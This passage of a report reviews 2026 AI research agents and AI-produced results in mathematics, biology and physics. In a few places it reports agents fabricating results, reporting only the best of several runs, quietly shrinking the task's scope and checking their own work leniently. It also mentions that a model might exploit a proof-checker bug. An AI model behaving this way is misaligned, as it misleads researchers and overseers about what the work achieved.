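The result is less impressive than it sounds. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of every three ordinary papers would have been accepted. People had also picked Sakana's three papers from a larger set of outputs, after checking that the code ran and the topic suited the workshop. Sakana's team acknowledges that none was good enough for the main conference.

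Other systems appear to have done better. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, had three of four papers accepted with varying amounts of human help. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript.

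Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons for treating such acceptances as weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also aren't expected to verify every detail. And because AI papers are cheap to produce, a company can submit many and announce only those accepted.

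Reviewers also can't see how an agent got its results. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the second version of the AI Scientist and a similar tool called Agent Laboratory. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that both tools fabricated results when experiments went badly, and that they ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah's team needed "a lot of sleuthing" to discover this, and a reviewer with only the manuscript and a few hours would probably have missed it.

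### Predicting discoveries

Being able to tell which advances are within reach helps a researcher choose what to work on. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this ability in six models. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which of several approaches would achieve it, and when it would appear. They also had to propose a method for achieving it. The main results cover advances that came after a model's training data ended.

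GPT-5.4, the model that was best at choosing approaches, picked the right one 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it answered only 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is no better than guessing and worse than always answering "no". The dates it gave were 9.5 months too late on average. When it had to propose a method in its own words, the method was usually feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the one that worked.

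The yes-or-no result may be a weak measure of foresight. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cut-off, which it could have read about. Many of the questions concern very specific claims, and Wu and colleagues made some of the false claims by altering true ones, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with fine detail. GPT-5.4 is also several versions behind the leading models of late 2026.

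A more demanding version of the idea is to train a model only on texts from before a certain date, then ask it to make a discovery that people made later. A model with a cut-off of 1913, for example, could have read about Einstein's special theory of relativity but not his general theory, which he completed in 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge is unreliable, so researchers have to train a new one from scratch.

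Several groups have built such models, though they are probably too weak for a fair test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists models with cut-offs between 1875 and 1930. One of the largest is Talkie, the 1930 model, whose makers trained it on 260 billion fragments of words, a small fraction of what leading models now learn from. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), which introduced a similar model with a 1914 cut-off, left open whether such models can ever match the reasoning of modern ones. If Talkie failed to make a discovery from the 1930s, that would be much less informative than a success, because the obvious explanation would be its small size and limited training data.

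Models with later cut-offs can be trained on much more text. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, but these models learn to fill in missing words and aren't built to propose hypotheses. A fair test would probably require training a full-sized modern model with a cut-off several years in the past, at great expense. Tests on unsolved problems don't need such a model, because the answers aren't in any model's training data.

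### Why the results differ

The two studies from the summer of 2026 both used Opus 4.8, so the age of the models can't explain the contrast between them. Age probably does explain some of the other failures, such as fabricated results, since Astra did much better than older models on Lee and colleagues' integrity check. There is less evidence that newer models have overcome the tendency to settle too early or stick with a failing approach. Lee and colleagues still list insufficient backtracking, lenient self-checking and quietly reducing the scope of the task among the recurring weaknesses of their nine agents.

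The harness accounts for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues built theirs for the task, and its features seem to have helped. Without its forum for sharing results, agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%, although each figure comes from a single run. A harness designed for open-ended research might bring similar gains. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness, but it made sweeping changes based on one pilot run and didn't fix the main problems.

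The standards were also very different. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat ideas that nobody had been able to refine, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write a paper fit for a top conference, which many human researchers fail to do. Still, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below that standard.

The most plausible remaining explanation is feedback. Chen and colleagues' agents got an independent score after every attempt and could make many attempts, so they could try an idea and keep it if it worked, with little need to judge which ideas were promising. A measurable target doesn't seem to be enough on its own, because some of Lee and colleagues' 15 problems had one, such as reconstructing a function faster than existing methods, and the agents failed those too. An agent with an open question has to decide whether an approach is hopeless or just needs a better test, and the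 agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly got this wrong. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of agents improving a search system for telecoms support tickets, found that the agents had a related habit of preferring small adjustments to rethinking the design.

If a program could reliably judge open-ended research, developers could use it to train research agents, much as they use tests to train coding agents. The reviewer agent in the shadow evaluations rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and 69% of the time it correctly predicted which of two biology ideas a scientist would find more novel. Existing methods were close to chance. For comparison, human conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better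 about 61% of the time. Models can apparently learn some of scientists' taste in ideas, but Si and colleagues' experience suggests that the ideas experts like best on paper are not always the ones that work.

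## AI results in mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Because the problems were unsolved, no model could have memorised the answers, and a program could check every step of the most important proofs. Mathematicians mostly trust the proofs that have passed such checks. They disagree about how much credit belongs to the AI and about the value of a proof that nobody understands.

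### How Lean checks a proof

Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians took it up later. A user writes a theorem in Lean's language and then a proof, usually with commands that split the problem into cases or apply an earlier theorem. Lean expands those commands into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, and rejects the proof if any step does not. An AI can make thousands of bad attempts without misleading anyone, because only proofs that pass the kernel's check count.

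A claim that a proof "is checked in Lean" can still mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run tests before trusting code that an AI wrote. The most important test is whether the formal statement matches the real problem. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, anyone can define a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Lean's syntax even lets a user redefine the whole numbers.

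The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ(*s*), which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has two parts, real and imaginary. The formal version in Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean proofs build, amounts to the claim that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Without the exception for the trivial zeros, the statement would be false. If ζ were carelessly defined as a function that is never zero, the statement would be true, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof of it, but the proof would show nothing about the actual hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared, so it is unlikely that anyone tailored the statement to the proof.

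The kernel could also have a bug that makes it accept a false proof. Lean has had one such bug, and a model trained to get its proofs accepted might find another. The main protection is that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and two versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

A proof can pass all of these checks without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. Until recently, mathematicians rarely had to separate checking a proof from understanding it, because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning.

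### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, made one of the first prominent claims that AI had solved open problems. He announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the public database of these problems, called this a misrepresentation. His database lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil withdrew the claim within days. Searching the literature this well is useful to researchers, but the results were not original contributions.

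People also overlook published solutions. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, records that a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, one that an AI wrote from instructions in ordinary English, resolved Erdős problem 707 in the same month. Two mathematicians, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, had found a counterexample themselves, then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different one in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question. The AI only wrote the code that confirmed both counterexamples.

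Models soon began to solve a few of these problems themselves. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, solved problem 728 with little human help. But a list of successes doesn't show how often the systems fail. In DeepMind's Erdős trial, which did measure this, the agent correctly answered the intended question on only about 2% of the problems. Newer models presumably do better, but most of the more famous results that followed came without a count of failed attempts.

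### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven "Millennium Prize" problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force. A second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The question is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always stay smooth. If not, it can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Clay accepts any of four answers. In versions A and B the flow stays smooth, while in C and D, which allow an outside force, it can break down.

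On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid at rest that a smooth force stirs into a vortex. The vortex spirals inwards, getting longer, thinner and faster until its speed is infinite, although its total energy stays finite. The hard part is finding a motion in which the terms of the equation that become infinite cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. For any velocity that becomes infinite, the equation gives the force that would produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too.

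People chose the problem and managed the search. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents working on an easier problem found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the rest.

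The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. In the work on Navier–Stokes, agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

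If OpenAI's account is right, the agents produced the core mathematics, and the proof comes close to the top grade on DeepMind's autonomy scale. The agents tried six Millennium problems, and OpenAI reported a solution to one. One solution in six attempts is a poor measure of the failure rate, because the researchers took agents off the other five problems partway through.

#### The dispute over credit

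Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether the agents had worked without his help. About a year earlier, he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had taken up an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which they explored with Anthropic's models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved a blow-up in the Euler equations. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) notes that they released that proof and others on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement, with Lean code that anyone could check.

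The pair had kept drafts in Codex, which gave OpenAI a possible route to their ideas. OpenAI replied on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the work before its release. It added that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. The company's stronger evidence is in the mathematics. It says the two proofs differ significantly, and its Euler result needs no outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

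Even by OpenAI's account, the effort began with a rumour about the pair's work. Knowing that someone has probably solved a famous problem is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it, and most mathematicians don't have that knowledge when they choose a problem.

#### How well it has held up

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that the proof, if it held up, would be by far the most important an AI had found. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper. A Cambridge team examined the paper and found in October that it doesn't match the Lean code. OpenAI responded, according to Hindustan Times, that its models may have produced two distinct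 proofs. If so, the code probably settles the problem, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn how it was solved will find a different argument, which Lean has not checked.

The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be slow. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### The October releases

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI. About 45% came with Lean code, and roughly 400 did not. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it counts only the errors found so far, and the papers are very hard to read. The papers with Lean code are safer, but Xena noted on 12 November that nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written code needs.

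Seven Lean specialists responded to the release in a joint essay, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, with or without Lean, but they object to calls to turn all of mathematics into Lean code as fast as possible. They think doing this badly would probably cause lasting damage. No one can say how many of the 722 results are more than minor until specialists sort them by significance.

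OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture. The conjecture is that a set containing a line segment of fixed length in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, and Wang won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026. OpenAI says its proof covers every dimension. It released the AI's output, which specialists had only begun to work through at the end of October.

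#### The exponential time hypothesis

The second claim is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic announced one on the same day. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, because every algorithm needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero. A disproof would remove an assumption behind hundreds of studies, but it would not make 3-SAT easy or settle whether P equals NP.

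Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California San Diego, proposed the hypothesis around 25 years ago. They and Ryan Williams of MIT told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that they were helping to organise an independent review of both claims. Paturi was surprised, while Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Two companies reaching the same surprising answer makes it more likely to be right if their arguments are independent, but neither claim should count as established before the review.

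#### Yang–Mills existence

The third result concerns another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Clay's problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it can be defined exactly and without contradiction, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only that the theory exists.

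OpenAI initially withheld the proof and asked five outside physicists to assess it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint. They mainly checked that the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, states the right problem. They published the code, but a 1,147-page version that OpenAI's AI had written in ordinary mathematical language had not been published. The committee members said they did not claim to fully understand it. Because the code is public, others can repeat the check, which matters because OpenAI chose the committee.

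People devised the strategy for the proof, which builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's official statement of the problem, says Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He told Mint he thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it decades ago.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have known since 1896 roughly how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the best simple estimate is a function called Li(*x*). The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this estimate never grows faster than about √*x* × log *x*, which is as small as it could be. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros of the zeta function, but checking them one by one could not prove it because there are infinitely many.

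Alpöge's announcement on 20 November also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study certain sequences of primes, such as those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

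Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. The proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", which transfer certain highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge warned in a footnote, reported by Hindustan Times, that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate his ignorance.

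#### Who has certified it?

On 21 November, the day after the announcement, people outside Alpöge's team confirmed that the formal statement correctly states the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct, and the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. IBTimes UK had written on the day of the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof, and Hindustan Times still said later that week that no one outside the team had reported confirming the statement.

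The certification rests on four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof-checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and others written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false result, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

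Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the checks. On 22 November, it still listed some as running, including a repeat check of the full proof by Lean's official kernel, according to the Russian-language report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). This matters little because other checkers had already accepted the whole proof. The log also shows that two tools matched all five of the library's main theorems to their intended statements, whereas the joint certificate names only the original hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

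Anthropic's shares began trading in the same week, so the company stood to gain from a spectacular result. That would be a serious reason to doubt most corporate claims about AI, but anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on this one. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, said he was 98% or 99% confident in the proof.

Besides a correct proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for the prize require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no award is possible before late 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and Clay has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the money, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute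 describes the announcement as historic but expects the route to a rigorous human understanding to be arduous.

That route may turn out shorter than the first reports implied. Alpöge later apologised for a joke about the widely quoted figure of 250,000 pages, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how long a written proof would be. He also admitted that the Lean code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one.

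#### Navier–Stokes without a force

Also on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force acting on it. If they are right, versions A and B of Clay's Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's proof had left open, are false.

This claim is much less secure than the Riemann proof. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that the pair did not release with the paper, though they say they will release it later. Nobody outside the team could fully check the result when it appeared, and Clay did not discuss the result in its December update.

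### Proof and understanding

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. It took nearly seventy, but the Riemann proof alone seems enough to say that a computer has now done so. The proof was new and correct, and specialists had wanted one for more than a century and a half. The claim of October 2025 failed because the solution was already in the literature, but that objection does not apply to a problem that generations of experts had studied and failed to solve.

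People posed all of these problems. That is a reason to doubt that the AI has all the abilities of a mathematician, but it has little bearing on whether the proofs are original. Grigori Perelman didn't pose the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, and his proof is still considered original.

The objection about understanding is more serious. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so most mathematicians were hoping for more than a bare confirmation. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told the New York Times. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to disprove his hypothesis, because a human can share the thinking behind a solution, and he says that thinking is often worth more than the solution. Clay takes a similar view, having set up its prizes partly to deepen human understanding.

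Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, agrees that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge for releasing the proof. He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. On this view, the proof gives mathematicians a starting point, and they are better off having it.

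Calegari seems to be right. A correct proof is useful even if nobody can follow it, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis and are now proven without that assumption. Explanations can also come quickly when a proof is short enough to read, as they did with the geometry result of May 2026. The Yang–Mills proof is less encouraging, since five expert physicists had a version in ordinary mathematical language and still did not claim to fully understand it.

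It is uncertain whether explanation will remain a human job. Paturi believes that people will continue to shape the direction of research. Impagliazzo, who is less confident, expects AI to take over most of the solving and leave people with verifying and explaining, but perhaps only "until next year, when AI progresses further".

Sceptics can also argue that AI has yet to build a theory, meaning a new set of concepts that makes a whole family of problems approachable. The Yang–Mills result fits their case. Balaban had already shown how to approach the problem, and the remaining work was difficult and enormous in scale, which suits thousands of agents running continuously. Witten calls the proof "a very important milestone" but sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap, the part of the problem that might explain why quarks bind together to form protons and neutrons. "At the risk of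 possibly sounding foolish," he said, "my guess is that it's pretty far off."

The Riemann proof is harder for sceptics to explain in this way, because mathematicians had no agreed programme that only needed more labour. But a person chose the approach, and until someone has worked through the Lean code, nobody can tell whether Claude's part contains new ideas that others can use or a very long and clever application of old ones. If an AI proved the mass gap without a human strategy, that would be much stronger evidence that it can build theories.

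## AI results in biology, chemistry and physics

AI systems have produced new results in the natural sciences, though none is as well checked as a proof verified by computer. A claim about cells or molecules has to be tested by experiment, which may take an afternoon or many years.

### The research cycle

Experimental research runs in a loop. A scientist proposes a hypothesis, predicts what should happen if it is true, runs an experiment and analyses the data. The result leads to a new or revised hypothesis, which needs another experiment.

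Adam, King's yeast robot, formed hypotheses, tested them in experiments and interpreted the results. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes but had not found the genes for them. A strain lacking the gene for a particular enzyme should grow differently on some nutrients. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reports that Adam used such differences to test 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and found support for 12 hypotheses. Adam's makers confirmed some of the results by hand, but this was not an independent check.

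King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs by screening compounds, learning which kinds worked and choosing the next batch accordingly. King considers Eve the forerunner of today's "self-driving laboratories", in which software uses each round of experiments to choose the next. These laboratories can find a better compound without identifying why it works, so they may automate the experiments while leaving the explanation to people. In 2023, a system called Coscientist connected language models to web search, code and automated chemistry equipment, which let them design and carry out chemistry tasks.

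### Three systems from 2025

Google's AI co-scientist, a separate system from the chemistry one, only generates hypotheses, and people do the experiments. Several copies of the Gemini model propose, discuss and improve the hypotheses, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) reports that the system suggested treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs, some of which inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory.

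The AI co-scientist's best-known success was its hypothesis that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already reached the same conclusion through experiments it had not yet published. Those experiments were good evidence that the hypothesis was correct, because they were done without the AI. The case is weaker evidence of originality, because the system had been given an earlier paper by the group that contained an important part of the answer, as New Scientist reported in 2025.

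FutureHouse's Robin carries out more of the research process. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) asked it for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature and suggested helping cells in the retina to clear away debris. Researchers tested its suggested drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed further experiments. It then chose ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. This is a new hypothesis with some laboratory support, but an effect on cells in a dish does not show that the drug prevents blindness.

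Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, reads papers and analyses data but does no laboratory work. People give it a dataset and a goal, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025), independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in a sample of the system's reports to be accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Discoveries usually depend on interpretation, so the overall figure overstates Kosmos's reliability on the statements that matter most. All three systems used models that are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

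### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its molecular biology laboratory. It said a system of 950 Claude agents had taken 21 hours to find a repeating pattern in the DNA around an enzyme. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but according to MIT Technology Review, Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before.

Repeated DNA sequences near an enzyme's gene interest biologists because of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Bacteria with this system keep short fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences. They copy the fragments into RNA, which guides an enzyme to cut matching DNA in an invading virus. Scientists can choose where the enzyme cuts by supplying their own guide RNA. Unfamiliar repeats near an enzyme's gene could belong to another programmable system.

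The pattern that Anthropic's agents found could also belong to something much less useful. To turn it into a tool, researchers would still have to find out whether the cell turns the repeats into a guide, what the enzyme does with that guide, and whether they can redirect the enzyme safely in human cells. With CRISPR, this took about 25 years, from 1987, when researchers in Japan noticed the repeats, to 2012, when others showed that they could program the enzyme. In its announcement, Anthropic called the pattern reminiscent of the one that led to CRISPR. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and spoke of a potential successor to CRISPR, The Economist reports. The biologist objected that such clusters are often easy to find, in a post that spread widely and that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed.

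The New York Times reported a different objection in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, some researchers already knew of the system, though Anthropic may still be right that no one had described the pattern in print. The group's findings might also have reached the agents.

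The group's account does not establish that they did. Two teams looking for repeats near enzymes could easily find the same one. Anthropic has the agents' logs and Claude's training data, which would help to settle the question. The Copenhagen account also partly supports the agents, because they picked out something that specialists had thought worth four years of work. Doing that in 21 hours would be useful even if it was not a discovery. But this is weak evidence that AI can make an original contribution in biology until someone outside Anthropic has shown what the system does and ruled out a leak.

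### Calculations in theoretical physics

AI has a better record in theoretical physics, where many problems come down to a calculation that other people can check. In February 2026, a group of physicists and OpenAI published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger of Harvard chose a problem that he and his collaborators had failed to solve. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Strominger said they might have found the trick themselves the next day, or might never have found it.

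A later result needed even less human help. Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes the 4gravitons blog, challenged AI companies to solve one of the big outstanding problems in his old field, the calculation of how particles scatter. Physicists do these calculations as a series of corrections, called loops, each much harder than the last. Anthropic's staff asked Claude which problem it was most likely to manage, gave it a one-sentence prompt for a nine-loop calculation and then mostly told it to keep going. Claude finished after using $1,000 to $2,000 of computing. Peter Woit's *Some HEP-TH News* (2026) reports that Lance Dixon, a specialist in these calculations, had techniques that allowed him to validate the result. Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, notes that Claude appears to have used known methods. The answer was new and correct, but it is not yet clear whether it will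 help physicists understand anything they wanted to understand.

AI can also let a physicist work outside his own speciality. In October, Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI for a year, posted a preprint on how to define certain particles on a lattice, a grid that physicists use in place of continuous space. According to Craig's account, quoted in Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), he proposed a strategy for extending a known result, GPT-6 Astra and outside experts helped revise the strategy over several rounds, and Astra led the final proof. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never written about lattice theory before.

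A correct proof can have little to do with the physical world. The experts who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof have released the full manuscript, along with material on another theory that OpenAI described as a "unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that this theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. If he is right, OpenAI's description is wrong even if the proof is correct.

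### The quantum gravity preprint

The most ambitious claim in physics is a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, which Venkatesa Chandrasekaran (2026) proposed on 25 November in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He lists Stanford as his affiliation and also works for OpenAI.

Physicists describe gravity with Einstein's general relativity and everything else with quantum mechanics. The usual quantum methods treat gravity as small ripples in a fixed spacetime, and some of the resulting corrections are infinite. Chandrasekaran starts instead with a "causal diamond", the region that light from one event can reach and from which light can reach a later event. Einstein's equations constrain the diamond's boundary. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints first, which leaves only the quantities that can vary independently, and then turns those into quantum operators by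 the standard procedure. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by summing over the possible states of their shared boundary.

His main check is a calculation in which a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, appears and disappears. He gets a finite answer, whereas expanding in powers of the strength of gravity first gives infinity. A simple integral, unrelated to his theory, shows how this can happen:

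∫₁^∞ d*x* / (*x*(1 + *gx*)) = ln(1 + 1/*g*)

The answer is finite for any positive *g*. But if you expand in powers of *g* before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/*x*, which is infinite. If gravity works in a similar way, the infinities come from the method of approximation.

Chandrasekaran also claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, which is a quarter of its surface area in natural units. His theory gives a small correction to that formula that another physicist had found by a different route. These are serious tests of consistency, but the entropy formula and its correction are theoretical results that nobody has confirmed by measurement. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist shortly before the preprint appeared, makes the general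 point that a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours.

In his acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran says he developed several of the calculations and proofs with Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. In October he had used a different project to explain how he divides such work. He chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while the agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). If he worked the same way here, the preprint is a collaboration directed by a person.

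#### Split reactions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Chandrasekaran's courage in pursuing something others thought impossible. Most physicists were much less enthusiastic. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the work did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He also asked Claude to review the paper, and it listed more than ten problems. Woit called the paper worthless and said he had looked through thousands of papers with similar claims, none of which had held up.

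Neither critic is entirely neutral. Oppenheim defends a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out, and Woit has long criticised hype in fundamental physics. But some of the objections are specific enough to check. General relativity requires that physical laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates. According to iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), one critic says Chandrasekaran assumes that his quantum theory has this property and never proves that a consistent theory with all the required properties exists. Xataka adds that the paper leaves out matter, relies on a step described as heuristic in its own footnote, and offers nothing that can currently be measured.

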